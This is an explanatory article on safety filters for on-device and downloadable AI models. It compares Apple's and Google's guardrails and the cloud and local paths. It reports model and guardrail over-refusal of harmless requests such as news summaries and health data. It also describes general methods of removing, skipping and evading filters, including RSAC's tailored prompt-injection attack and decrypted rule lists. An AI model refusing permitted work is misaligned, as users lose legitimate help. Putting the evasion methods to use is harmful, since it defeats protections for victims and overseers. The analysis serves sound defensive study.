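# Safety filters on user-controlled devices: where they sit, how they are bypassed, and what providers keep in the cloud

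## What a safety filter is and who controls the device it runs on

A safety filter is software, separate from an AI model, that checks what a person asks the model or what the model produces and can block either. In most chatbots, the filter and the model both run in the provider's data centre, and the user sees only the result. But phones and laptops now also come with on-device models, which run on the user's own hardware, and anyone can download the weights of many other models (the numbers a model learns in training) and run them at home. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI in phones and defences against them, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) credit running models locally with better privacy, shorter delays and the ability to work offline. They also attribute new risks to it, because an attacker can reach a model that is on the device. The attacker can also reach any filter that comes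 with the model, and may be the same person whose requests the filter is meant to check.

### The layers a request meets

Providers usually layer several protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, calls this "defence in depth". Its typical example combines a model trained for safety, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring.

The interface is the first limit on what a user can request. An app with only a "summarise" button gives its user few ways to ask for anything else, while a programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests to a model, accepts whatever text a developer's code supplies.

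The input filter comes next and checks the request before the model processes it. It can be simple. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes one that, together with its output check, takes about 200 lines of ordinary Python and makes no network calls. The program searches the prompt for patterns that suggest any of ten categories of harm, or a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get a model to break its rules. It combines the matches into a risk score from 0 to 4. It lowers the score if the prompt contains a phrase from a list of harmless homonyms, such as "kill a process" in computing, unless the prompt also looks like a jailbreak. Other filters are guard models, usually small trained classifiers, which can respond to a text's meaning as well as its wording.

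If the request passes, the model may still decline it. The model learns this trained refusal largely from human feedback, and it is stored in the weights. It can't be deleted like a file, but further training can weaken or erase it. That training doesn't have to change the whole model. It can instead produce an adapter, often of a type called LoRA, which is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when loaded alongside the original ones. Developers use adapters to fit a model to a particular task, but adapters can also undo trained refusal.

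The output filter then checks the reply, since a harmless-looking prompt can still produce a harmful answer. In *Enmo Safety*, the program replaces the reply with a short refusal and a safer alternative if the prompt's risk score has reached a threshold and the reply also reads like working instructions, with numbered steps, code or quantities.

In addition to these automatic checks, providers have a usage policy, which sets out in writing what people may do with the model. They enforce it through contracts, app reviews, account suspensions, or the software itself. The last safeguard is monitoring use after the fact. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company can do when it hosts the model: check who its customers are, watch for misuse, act against accounts that break the rules, and patch or withdraw a model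 found to be dangerous. All of this depends on the company learning how people use the model, which it can't do if the model runs on a laptop with the network off.

### Degrees of control over a device

A phone's owner may have only partial control over it. An ordinary user can open apps and change personal settings but cannot rewrite the operating system. Apps cannot rewrite it either. Android's *System and kernel security* explains that each app runs as if it were a separate user, so one app cannot read or alter another's files unless a developer shares them.

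An administrator, who on a home computer is usually the owner, can do much more. In its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix (revised in May 2026), Microsoft describes administrators as "in control of the security of a device" and notes that they can disable security features and uninstall updates. Windows has a feature that restricts which programs can run, and Microsoft accordingly does not commit to fixing bypasses of it that require administrator rights.

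Root access is full administrative control, enough to change or replace the system software. On Android, only the kernel (the core of the operating system) and a few services have it by default. Owners of many Android phones can get it by unlocking the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and installing a different system. Unlocking erases the phone's data so that a thief can't read it this way. Gaining root through a software bug doesn't trigger this erasure.

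Manufacturers' main defence is secure boot, in which each stage of start-up cryptographically checks the next before handing over to it. Android's *Verified Boot* describes a chain that starts in protected hardware and runs through the bootloader to the system software, with a further check that prevents a return to older versions. While this chain is in force, even someone with root access cannot permanently change the operating system. But the protection applies only while the bootloader is locked. According to Android's *Device state*, a locked device boots only a properly signed system, whereas an unlocked one shows a warning and then boots whatever system is installed.

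While secure boot works inside the machine, attestation lets someone elsewhere learn what the machine is running from a cryptographically signed statement. *RFC 9334*, a reference architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), describes a device that produces evidence about itself and a verifier that compares the evidence with known good values. A third party, such as a bank's server, then uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. The evidence builds up in layers. Permanent start-up code measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel could measure an app. In one of the document's examples, a manufacturer releases an AI model, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that pass, and the possible attackers include the manufacturer's own customer.

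A trusted execution environment goes further by putting part of the machine beyond its owner's control. It is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine, including the main operating system, cannot read or alter. *TZ-LLM* (2025) uses one, the TrustZone feature of Arm chips, to protect a language model's weights from theft. Its design treats the phone's ordinary operating system as untrusted, so root access alone should not expose the weights. It does not cover physical attacks on memory, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory, and the phone's owner is the person best placed to attempt them. Huang and colleagues find that defences across the field are similarly partial and reduce speed or convenience, though many published attacks also rest on strong assumptions.

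Isolation has another weakness when it is used to enforce a filter rather than to hide a model. If the filter runs inside the protected area and the model runs outside it, a person with root access can leave the filter intact and never send it anything to check. Isolation helps enforcement only if the model's answers can't reach the user without passing through the filter.

### What inspection and change cost

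A processor cannot execute instructions that it cannot read, so even a filter that is encrypted in storage has to be in memory in usable form when it runs. Whoever fully controls the machine controls that memory. The same limit applies to encryption keys on Android. An app can keep its key on a remote server, but the key has to reach the app to be used, and root users can then access it.

Security researchers call someone in this position a "man at the end", as opposed to an eavesdropper in the middle of a connection. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (De Sutter, 2025) describes an adversary with debuggers, emulators, custom operating systems and a full view of the program's internal state. De Sutter concludes that present techniques cannot completely prevent such attacks, and that an adversary with enough time and resources can always succeed. Software protection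 therefore aims to make an attack cost more than it brings in.

A safety filter can often achieve that aim. Someone who wants one forbidden paragraph will probably not spend weeks taking a program apart, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that many users of downloadable models will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. But the effort falls mostly on whoever does it first. De Sutter notes that once somebody publishes an analysis tool, everyone can reuse it. A filter that only an expert can remove may therefore protect very little a month after an expert posts the result.

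AI is also changing how much effort the first attempt takes, though the evidence is still thin. The security company Elastic found that language models make reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code) accessible to more people, but that heavy obfuscation (deliberate scrambling of the code) still greatly increases the computing power and time needed. Another security firm, Quarkslab, asked AI agents to recover hidden text from a series of increasingly hardened programs. Its *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, from August 2026, concluded that a customer who had declared obfuscation finished was not right, but not entirely wrong either.

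### Removal, skipping and evasion

People defeat filters in three ways, which require quite different abilities. *Removal* means disabling a protection by changing the software or weights that contain it. A person who runs a model with a separate filter program can switch the program off, which Casper and colleagues call trivial for anyone with access to the model. Retraining a model until it no longer refuses is also removal. *Skipping* means leaving the protection in place and using a different model, as when a laptop's built-in assistant declines a request and the owner opens another app whose model has no filter. *Evasion* means getting prohibited content past a protection that is still running as designed, for example by rewording a request until the filter no longer recognises it.

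Removing a filter requires control of the device, and skipping it requires a good enough alternative. Evading it requires only patience and some clever wording.

When a model and its filter run on the provider's server, the user has no copy of the filter to change, so removing it would mean breaking into the provider's systems. The user also can't reach that model without its filter, although other models remain available. But the user still writes the prompts and can try to word them to get past the filter. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developers had made models harder to attack during 2025, but that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors,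 reported that the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities could still be consistently circumvented.

Running the filter on a server lets the provider see attempts to get past it. The provider can notice nine blocked requests from one account and act before the tenth. When the filter runs on a phone, the provider doesn't see the attempts, so the user can keep trying indefinitely.

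### Why no filter is perfect in general

Better filters make evasion harder. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 5 November 2026) proves exactly when a filter can make evasion impossible without blocking anything legitimate. The paper treats a policy as a set *B* of forbidden texts, and a guard as any program that takes a prompt and an output and answers "block" or "pass". A guard is exact if it blocks everything in *B* and passes everything else. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if *B* is decidable, which means that some algorithm can take any text, always finish, and correctly answer whether the text is in *B*.

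An algorithm that decides *B* is already an exact guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide *B*. To find out whether a text *w* is forbidden, they search through the model's prompts and random choices until one combination produces *w*, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every text. They then give that prompt and *w* to the guard, whose verdict shows whether *w* is forbidden. If *B* is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could correct any finite number with a list of exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide *B*.

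A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, so an exact filter can enforce it, but a ban on every program that would perform a harmful action when run is undecidable. The reason is much the same as why no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a related result for AI agents that run code. For the classes of dangerous programs it considers, no algorithmic guardrail can block every program in the class without also blocking others, and no finite blacklist can block every program in the class, even if it's allowed to block others.

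The theorem does not give error rates, because the infinitely many mistakes could all fall on texts that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks permitted outputs as rarely as one likes, although no general method can construct it for an undecidable policy. Because real models stop at some maximum length, an exact guard for them exists in principle, but they also prove that no general method can construct it from the length limit alone. A monitor that observes every action of a running program and can stop each one can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly.

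The result therefore rules out only a general promise of perfect enforcement for policies about meaning or effect, whether the filter runs on a phone or a server. A simpler calculation in the same paper is more useful for understanding evasion. Suppose an adversary accounts for a share α of uses, gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and does harm of at least λ with each success. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ, however small the guard's average error in ordinary traffic. A filter that is right 99.9% of the time on everyday requests may still do badly against the few people who are trying to beat it.

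### Whom a filter protects

How much any of this matters depends on who wants the filter gone.

Some filters protect the user from other people. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents one for AI agents that operate a phone's screen on the owner's behalf. Existing filters for these agents send every screen to a remote server, including payments, messages and medical records. The *MobileGrail* filter is small enough to run on the phone, and it can intervene from the first action that the owner's instructions no longer explain. The owner has no reason to remove such a filter. An attacker, perhaps someone who plants misleading text for the agent to find, normally doesn't control the phone and so has to evade the filter instead of removing it. A local filter therefore suits this purpose well, but a phone can run only a small one with a short memory, and the evidence of danger may lie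 many steps back.

Other filters protect other people from the user. They are meant to stop the user from producing threats, malicious software or fake sexual images of a real person, so the person with a motive to bypass the filter also controls the device. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the science of preventing AI-made child abuse imagery and "nudification" as comparatively mature, but lacking standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that people cannot easily remove.

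A filter on a child's phone, under rules that a parent sets, fits neither description. The parent has something like an administrator's role, and the child is the ordinary user. The child may want the filter off, and so may an adult who is pressing the child for pictures. The parent wants it on, or at least wants to be the one who decides. A parent who switches it off is using a setting, not bypassing the filter. The child has the phone most of the day, and so has better access to the hardware than the parent does. But the parent can pick up the phone and may notice clues that a distant provider might never see, such as that the phone has been erased or, on an Android phone, that an unlocked-bootloader warning appears every time it starts.

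### One request on two paths

Suppose a man with root access to his device asks a writing assistant to draft threats against a former partner, which the provider's usage policy forbids. On the local path, an on-device model handles the request with the network off. On the cloud path, the app sends the request to the provider's servers under his account, and the provider keeps logs.

| Step | Local path: who can intervene | Local path: record | Cloud path: who can intervene | Cloud path: record |
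|---|---|---|---|---|
| App or interface | The app's developer, through its design; the man, by altering the app | Whatever the app saves on the device | The developer; the provider, which can reject the account or the request | Account, time and request |
| Input filter | The filter, unless the man has disabled it | A local log at most, which he can erase | The provider's filter; he can only reword | The filter's verdict |
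| Trained refusal | The model, unless he has retrained or replaced it | None, unless the app saves the exchange | The model; he cannot touch its weights | The model's reply |
| Output filter | The filter, unless he has disabled it | A local log at most | The provider's filter | The verdict and the blocked text |
| Usage policy | The provider, if somebody reports him | The terms he accepted | The provider, by warning or suspending him | A history of enforcement on the account |
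| Later monitoring | The recipient of the threats; police who examine the device | The message, once he sends it, and any traces on the device | The same people, and the provider's reviewers | Server logs, for as long as the provider keeps them |

The entries for the record matter as much as those for intervention. If a user disables the local filter, the provider never finds out and has nothing to fix. If the user gets past the cloud filter with prompts, the attempts are in the logs, and the provider can close the account and improve the filter for every other user on the same day. The user can then skip the filter by switching to a local model, and the provider can't stop that.

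The cloud path also depends on the provider keeping logs. Some companies now run private clouds, which are remote computers designed so that the company cannot read or keep what users send. Users still cannot reach a filter there, but most of the entries in the last column no longer apply.

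## Apple's on-device language model and the filters around it

The iPhone, iPad and Mac include an Apple language model that can work offline. Its safety filters also run on the customer's device, but Apple keeps a good deal of control. An iPhone's owner does not normally have root access, and an app can't open the model's files and run them directly. The app has to send its request to the operating system, which passes it through the filters.

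### The models and the way apps reach them

In June 2026 Apple introduced its third generation of foundation models (general-purpose models that support many features), a family of five that it built with Google. Two run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, or weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, too many to fit comfortably in a phone's working memory, so the device keeps the full model in flash storage. A small block that is always loaded processes the prompt and selects the relevant parts of the model, and the device runs only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. According to Krause's *Apple Foundation Modelle*, the strongest on-device models need an iPhone 17 Pro or one of a few iPads and Macs. The other three run on Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

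Apps reach the on-device model through the Foundation Models framework, a part of the operating system that Apple opened to outside developers in 2025 (Apple, 2025). An app sends text to the framework and gets back a reply or an error. *Rotten Apples*, a technical account from RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, describes the filters and the model as parts of one indivisible call. As far as the researchers could tell, neither users nor apps can read the model's plaintext weights, and nobody can prompt the model without passing through the filters. The filters are outside the app, so its developer can't remove them by changing the app's code.

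But developers can skip Apple's guardrails by choosing another model, which Apple supports as an ordinary feature. Apple's *Foundation Models framework* describes using the same interface for Claude, Gemini and other companies' server models, and Apple's technical documentation, *Foundation Models*, covers sending requests to an open model that runs on the device. In code that developers have posted, the guardrail setting belongs to Apple's own model and not to the whole session, so a substitute model probably has only the protections that its supplier or the app's developer has added.

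### What happens to a prompt

Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, explains that the company's safety filters, which it calls guardrails, check both the model's input and its output. The input includes the developer's instructions (which apply to the whole session), the prompt, and any tool calls (requests the model makes to functions in the app, such as a search). When a mail app asks the model to summarise a message, for example, the message is part of the prompt, so the guardrails check it too.

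If the input guardrail finds unsafe content, the operating system never runs the model, and the app gets an error. If the prompt passes, the model processes it but may decline because of its refusal training. If the model writes a summary, the output guardrail checks it. If that guardrail finds something unsafe, the call fails and the app never receives the text. RSAC inferred this order from the outside because Apple had published few details, and said only that this "appears" to be what happens.

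At least some of the guardrails are guard models, including ones for specific languages. Native speakers refine Apple's red teaming, in which people deliberately try to get bad output from a model. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple's 2025 technical report, describes the guardrails' purpose as "a base level of safety". Apple expects developers to add protections that suit their own apps.

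A request to Apple's on-device model can fail because a guardrail stopped it or because the model refused it, and an app's user may see the same blank space in both cases. The guardrail is software separate from the model. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, Apple engineer Ziqiao Chen explained that a guardrail error means the system judged that a prompt might contain "sensitive or unsafe content". A refusal comes from the model's weights, after the prompt has passed the input check. Apple can loosen a guardrail without changing the model, but to change how readily the model refuses, it has to retrain or replace the model, or add an adapter.

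One developer ran into this difference with an App Store health app that wrote short summaries of users' own glucose readings and menstrual-cycle data and gave no medical advice. In a forum thread titled *Foundation Models*, the developer reported that the app had worked reliably on iOS 26 since early 2026, but that every request failed on the second beta of iOS 27 with the same phone, code and prompts. The app received a refusal from the model, not a guardrail error. Two features with differently built prompts failed in the same way, and relaxing the guardrails made no difference. The developer suspected that the new model had become too sensitive to terms such as "progesterone" and "diabetes". The type of error supports blaming the model, though one developer's tests can't establish which words were responsible. Another developer replied that a journaling app had the same trouble on iOS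 27 while an identical copy ran well on iOS 26.

Someone trying to evade these protections has to get past both the guardrails and the model's own refusals. The model may refuse a request that the guardrails miss, and if it does answer, the output guardrail may still block the reply.

### The permissive setting

A summary of an article about a murder trial has to mention the murder, so a filter for violent content will tend to flag the article, the summary or both. The reader already has the article, though, and learns nothing dangerous from a shorter version. Apple therefore offers developers a setting called permissive content transformations for apps that rework existing text. A member of Apple's staff recommended it for news articles in the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, describing it as a way to "turn the guardrails off".

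The setting leaves the model's trained refusals in place. The same reply warned that the model may still decline, and that turning the guardrails off is appropriate only in some cases. The health app's developer had tried the setting, and the request got past the classifier but the model refused it.

The permissive setting also works only when the app asks for plain text. The ordinary guardrails still apply to guided generation, which many apps use to have the model fill in a fixed structure, such as a form with spaces for a name, a nationality and a date of birth. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer described an app that answers questions about professional snooker players. With the default settings, "Tell me about Judd Trump", a question about one of the players, produced a guardrail error. With the permissive setting, the model fetched his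 details and wrote a factual answer in plain text. But the developer wanted player cards and match tables, which require guided generation, and the error came back. One idea in the post was to have the model return only the player's ID number and let the app fill in the name, which would keep the name out of the output, though the user would still have to type it.

The app's developer, not its user, chooses the setting. But anyone with a Mac and some programming knowledge can write a small program for personal use and select the permissive setting for requests that have nothing to do with transforming text. Only Apple's guidance and contract forbid this, and trained refusal is then the main automatic protection left. The guardrails seem meant mainly to protect Apple's reputation and people who use other people's apps. Apple can't have designed them chiefly to stop the machine's owner, since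 it lets developers switch them off for plain text.

### Harmless requests that the filters stopped

The news-summary complaint came from a developer of a news-feed reader, who was testing the framework before its first public release in 2025. Articles from mainstream outlets such as Politico kept failing, as did any article about a death. A developer building an offline camping assistant reported guardrail errors on more than half of prompts, including some about purifying water and where to pitch a tent. Another developer found that the third beta blocked "What is the capital of France?" and the same question about other real countries, but answered it for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The developer guessed that real country names were triggering a guardrail against politics. By the fourth beta, the question worked for both real and fictional countries.

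Complaints continued after release. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, the developer of an App Store app wrote that requests that had worked a few weeks earlier began failing around the release of iOS and macOS 26.5. The developer had changed nothing and learned of the problem from users.

These reports can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people post on forums about failures rather than successes, and several of the worst cases come from unfinished software. The camping developer's "more than half" describes one person's prompts during one beta. The reports do show that the guardrails have blocked plainly harmless requests, and that an update can break an app whose code hasn't changed.

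Chen passed the original report to Apple's framework team. Apple's staff later apologised "for all the headaches" and said that work on false positives was under way. They asked developers to send in the prompts that had failed, along with their language and region, because the guardrails vary by locale. In response to the complaint about 26.5, staff recommended filing a report with the full instructions, prompt and tools. For the individual error, Chen advised rephrasing the prompt, removing words that might be sensitive, or adding detail if the prompt was short.

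Apple needs those reports because it has no logs of on-device requests and so can't find cases like the snooker player's itself. But people who bypass a guardrail on purpose are unlikely to report it, so Apple probably hears far more about filters that are too strict than about filters that are too weak.

Over-blocking can weaken protection as well as annoy people. One developer in the first thread was building an app that would handle users' private material. The developer's own journal, which discussed a violent crime against a friend, had triggered the guardrail in a test. The developer was considering having the app catch the error and send the same text to a downloaded model. Every request that Apple's guardrail blocked, rightly or wrongly, would then go to a model without that guardrail.

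Apple has published little that would show how often the guardrails let harmful content through or block acceptable requests. For the safety evaluation described in its 2025 technical report, people inside and outside the company graded responses with help from automatic graders, and purpose-built test sets covered summarising, answering questions and brainstorming on sensitive subjects. In the quality comparison in Apple's June 2026 overview, graders preferred the new AFM 3 Core's text on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. On safety, Apple says only that the latest models "show significant progress", and gives no rate of harmful answers or wrongly blocked requests. It promised updated evaluations in a technical report later that summer, but does not appear to have released one by early December.

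### What developers and users agree to

Apple supplements the guardrails with a usage policy for developers, the Foundation Models Framework Acceptable Use Requirements. Any developer who accesses or prompts the model through the framework must follow these requirements and "maintain reasonable guardrails supporting" them, according to a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*. An app that uses the permissive setting therefore still needs reasonable limits of its own. AppleMagazine reported that Apple revised these terms after its developer conference in June 2026 and grouped its AI rules in a separate subsection.

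The policy also covers adapters. Apple's developer agreement of October 2025 defined these as tuning the framework's model "for a purpose permitted by" the requirements (Apple, 2025). Developers had to keep adapters compatible with the current model, or their apps might stop working on the current operating system. An adapter changes the model but not the separate guardrails, so it could weaken the model's trained refusals while Apple's input and output checks kept running. An adapter combined with the permissive setting could weaken both the refusals and the checks for plain text.

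Apple can most easily enforce the policy through app review. It examines apps before they enter its App Store, and can reject an app or remove it later. Reviewers can see what an app is for and try its features, so they should catch one that openly advertises a forbidden use. But they can't foresee what users will type, so a general writing assistant may properly pass review and later receive a request for threats against a former partner.

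Review also has gaps on the Mac, where people can install software from outside the store and run programs they have written themselves. macOS 27 adds a command-line tool for Apple's models, which can also make them available to other programs on the same computer. The tool's legal notice forbids programmatic use of the models except where Apple expressly permits it, but Apple has little means of checking whether private users at home comply. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer asked whether an app sold to the public could use the tool this way. This is technically possible, but the tool's licence may not allow it.

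Users also accept the *Apple Intelligence Usage Terms*, in which Apple reserves the right to restrict, suspend or end a person's access for abusive, fraudulent or illegal use, among other things. The factors it lists for judging unreasonable use are the volume, frequency and complexity of requests, the demand on the system and patterns of use. These would help Apple find someone overloading a server much more than they would help it find one cruel message generated offline on a phone.

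### The published rule files

Some of Apple's filtering relies on written rules as well as trained models, and Apple encrypted the files containing these rules. In 2025 a researcher published decrypted copies, which users of the discussion site Tildes examined in *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*. One reader found what looked like rules for Apple's image generator, with many slurs and insults that it should not draw. Another found lists for suggested email replies. The American list banned phrases such as "white people" and "illegal immigrant", and the Danish list had the same phrases in translation. That reader had expected terms related to Danish prejudices, and concluded that Apple mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity in the United States. The translated list could equally be a sign of haste, but it suggests that the filter's coverage outside English was thin when Apple wrote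 those files. Apple has since described language-specific guard models and testing by native speakers.

Lists of phrases can't distinguish a slur from a news report about one, or a politician from a snooker player with the same surname. A trained classifier can also confuse two people who share a surname, and the developer's tests don't show which component caused the trouble over Judd Trump.

Encryption could not keep the rules secret for long, because the device has to decrypt them before it can apply them. Once one person had done the difficult work of decrypting them, everyone else could read them. Prompts found earlier in Apple's software had been readable without decryption. Willison (2024) commented on these in August 2024, including one containing the instruction "Do not hallucinate" and another that seemed to be a safety filter for images, which he thought would be easy to trick.

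The published rules don't disable the filter on anyone's phone, but they make it easier to evade, because a person who can read a list of banned phrases knows which wordings to avoid without trial and error. They also let outsiders check Apple's choices, as the reader of the Danish list did. A provider should therefore assume that people will read any rule it ships to a device, and should not rely on a rule that works only while it is secret. Trained classifiers are less exposed in this respect, because even someone who has the weights can't read off what the classifier will block, although they can test a private copy without limit.

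### The RSAC test and the repair

Two security firms have published tests of the on-device model, with very different results. CyCraft's *A First Look*, from June 2025, tested it with 196 prompt injections, which are instructions inserted into text and meant to make the model follow them instead of its developer's. Another language model judged the results, and a guardrail error counted as a failed attack. CyCraft found that Apple's model resisted the attacks well.

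RSAC's researchers designed an attack specifically for this model. They combined a method for making the model follow planted instructions with a method for disguising text to get past both the guardrails and the model's own training. For each trial, they randomly selected a task, an offensive sentence and a Wikipedia paragraph from three collections and hid the attack in the harmless text. They then called the model through the operating system, as an app would. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 prompts, meaning the user would have seen the offensive sentence on the screen. Given the sample size, the true rate could be about eight percentage points higher or lower.

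The two results are compatible. CyCraft used an existing general method for testing models, while RSAC tailored its attack to the target. Guardrails that stop familiar attacks may do poorly against a new one. RSAC's figure is therefore a better estimate of what a skilled attacker could do in 2025, while CyCraft's better reflects what an unskilled attacker could do.

RSAC assumed an outside attacker who controls a web page or email that the victim's app feeds to the model. In *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using apps open to the attack. The estimate is rough because RSAC based it on counts of App Store reviews, assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one. RSAC also warned that an attacker might reach health records or family videos through such apps. That is an extrapolation, since the test measured offensive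 text on a screen, and the harm would depend on what each app lets the model see and do. RSAC had seen no sign of anyone using the attack outside its laboratory.

In this attack, the phone's owner is the victim and wants the filter to work. RSAC did not test an owner who wants forbidden text, but its result is evidence that such an owner could have used the same weakness to evade the guardrails. The owner could also choose the whole prompt and retry in private.

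The test shows much less about whether the filters can be removed. The researchers did not switch off the filters or alter the model, and they reported no access to its plaintext weights. That is some evidence that Apple's arrangement makes removal harder, at least for someone without control of the operating system, but not proof, because RSAC was looking for something else. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, studied Apple's smaller system models, not this one, and found that the sealed system volume (the part of storage whose integrity the device checks at start-up) was the only barrier to altering them. An owner also has little reason to remove the filters from a 3-billion-parameter model when they can download an unfiltered one.

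RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025. Apple hardened its systems in iOS and macOS 26.4, released 160 days later on 24 March 2026. It is unclear how much of that delay was spent devising a fix and how much waiting for a release. The size of the improvement is also unknown, because RSAC did not publish the attack's success rate against the repaired version. The fix protected each device only once its owner had installed the update.

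This delay matters most when the attacker is an outsider. A victim who knows about the attack has good reason to update, and phones prompt users to install updates, but an owner who wants to evade the guardrails has a reason not to update and can keep the old version for as long as the apps still run on it.

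## Gemini Nano on Android and the effect of rooting the phone

Android's arrangement is much like Apple's. The operating system includes a language model, Gemini Nano, and apps reach it through a system service called AICore, which also runs Google's safety filters. But owners of many Android phones can unlock the bootloader, replace the system software and gain root access, which iPhone owners normally can't do. The filters then run under an operating system that the owner controls.

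### AICore and the apps that use it

AICore runs on Android 14 and later and works without an internet connection, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. It downloads Gemini Nano, keeps it up to date and runs it for every app that uses it, so apps don't each need a copy. Google (2026) reported in April that more than 140 million devices had the model. The newest version, Nano 4, runs on Pixel 11 phones and Samsung's latest folding phones.

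Apps send their requests through ML Kit, Google's toolkit for adding machine learning to apps. At first it offered outside developers fixed tasks, such as summarising a text or describing an image. In October 2025 Google began letting apps send their own prompts (Chang, Yan and Li, 2025, *ML Kit's Prompt API*). This loosened the interface's limit on requests, since a developer can now ask directly for a threatening letter.

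Some usage limits remain. According to Google's *Get started with Prompt API*, input must be under 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 English words), and Google advises against uses that need more than 256 tokens of output. AICore also gives each app a quota and serves an app only while it is in the foreground. These rules save battery and memory. They would hinder someone generating thousands of spam messages but would hardly affect someone who wants one cruel message, which fits easily into 256 tokens.

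### Google's three layers of protection

*An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024), published in October 2024, is Google's fullest account of the model's safety and describes three layers. Google trains the base model to be safe, which includes teaching it to refuse unsafe requests. It also trains adapters that fit the model to particular tasks, and includes safety examples from each task in the training data so that the extra training doesn't weaken the base model's safety training. Filters then check the prompt and the model's output before the app receives anything.

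The filters are still there, and the diagrams in Google's current developer documentation, *Gemini Nano*, show safety checks on both the model's input and its output. Google's *GenAiException.ErrorCode* lists different errors that apps can receive when a request fails a "policy check" and when a generated response fails one. *GenerativeAIException.ErrorCode*, Google's error list for an earlier toolkit, was more direct and gave "safety filtering triggering" as a possible cause.

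The adapters now cover a smaller share of what apps can do. Google's *Send custom requests with Gemini Nano direct model access* says that each set task has a fixed adapter and a built-in prompt. An app that writes its own prompts uses the shared base model instead. The safety examples in the summarising adapter therefore probably do nothing for such prompts, which are the easiest to misuse and have only the base model's training and the filters to restrain them.

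An app can request the reply in pieces and show the text as the model generates it. If the reply then fails the output filter's check partway through, an error can interrupt it after the app has received the beginning. Google suggests that developers consider removing this partial text from the screen, so whether the user can still read it depends on the app.

Google doesn't appear to offer developers anything like Apple's permissive setting. The prompt options it lists control the randomness, number and length of replies, not the filters. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developers from bypassing the safety features, extracting the model's weights, giving medical advice, or using the model in an app that people under 18 are likely to use. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps.

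Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the layers work. Zhang and Couque write that the filters help stop unsafe content "without any loss in quality", but do not report how often the filters miss harmful replies or block harmless ones. Google has validated free prompts only in English and Korean, so the filters' performance in other languages is even less certain.

### Isolation and the missing prompt history

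AICore follows the rules of Private Compute Core, a part of Android for features that handle sensitive data. Google announced Private Compute Core in 2021 and described its design in *Android Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022). Android isolates AICore from most other software on the phone, except for a short list of system components that Google can change only through a full system update.

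AICore also has no direct internet access, so it downloads new models through a companion app. Google has published the companion app's code, so outsiders can check what it sends. Google's *Private Compute Services* (2021) describes how the app can check a download against a public log to confirm that the file is official.

Zhang and Couque give the example of a keyboard that suggests replies. The keyboard would ordinarily need to read the conversation. Under these rules, isolated code reads it, gets suggestions from Gemini Nano and passes only those to the keyboard. AICore handles each app's requests separately and keeps no record of the input or output.

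This is good for privacy, but it also means that Google has no prompt history to check for repeated misuse. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for suspicious behaviour across its generative AI products, including attempts to get round safety protections. With AICore they have nothing to review, and even the filter on the phone cannot tell when a user keeps rewording a forbidden request. An app can include earlier turns of a conversation in its request, but the app chooses which ones.

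According to Google's *Terms & Privacy*, ML Kit doesn't send inputs or outputs to the company, but it does send figures on performance and use, partly to "detect misuse or abuse". Google might therefore notice an app that makes an extraordinary number of requests, but it couldn't read them to tell whether they were harmful.

AICore's rules don't stop an app from saving what its user types, so the app's developer could keep a history. The developer could then spot repeated attempts and close the user's account, but this doesn't help when the user wrote the app.

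### What a phone can prove about itself

Android's isolation rules hold against ordinary apps, but an owner with root access can change the software that enforces them, and so could in principle change AICore or its filters. There seems to be no published test of how much work this would take. Google's defence is to detect modified phones and withhold things from them, and Android has three mechanisms that can help.

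Verified boot, the chain of start-up checks described earlier, reports its result to the phone and the person holding it, but not to Google. It also checks only the software the phone starts with, so an attacker may still exploit a bug later. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts about 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities in Linux, whose kernel Android uses.

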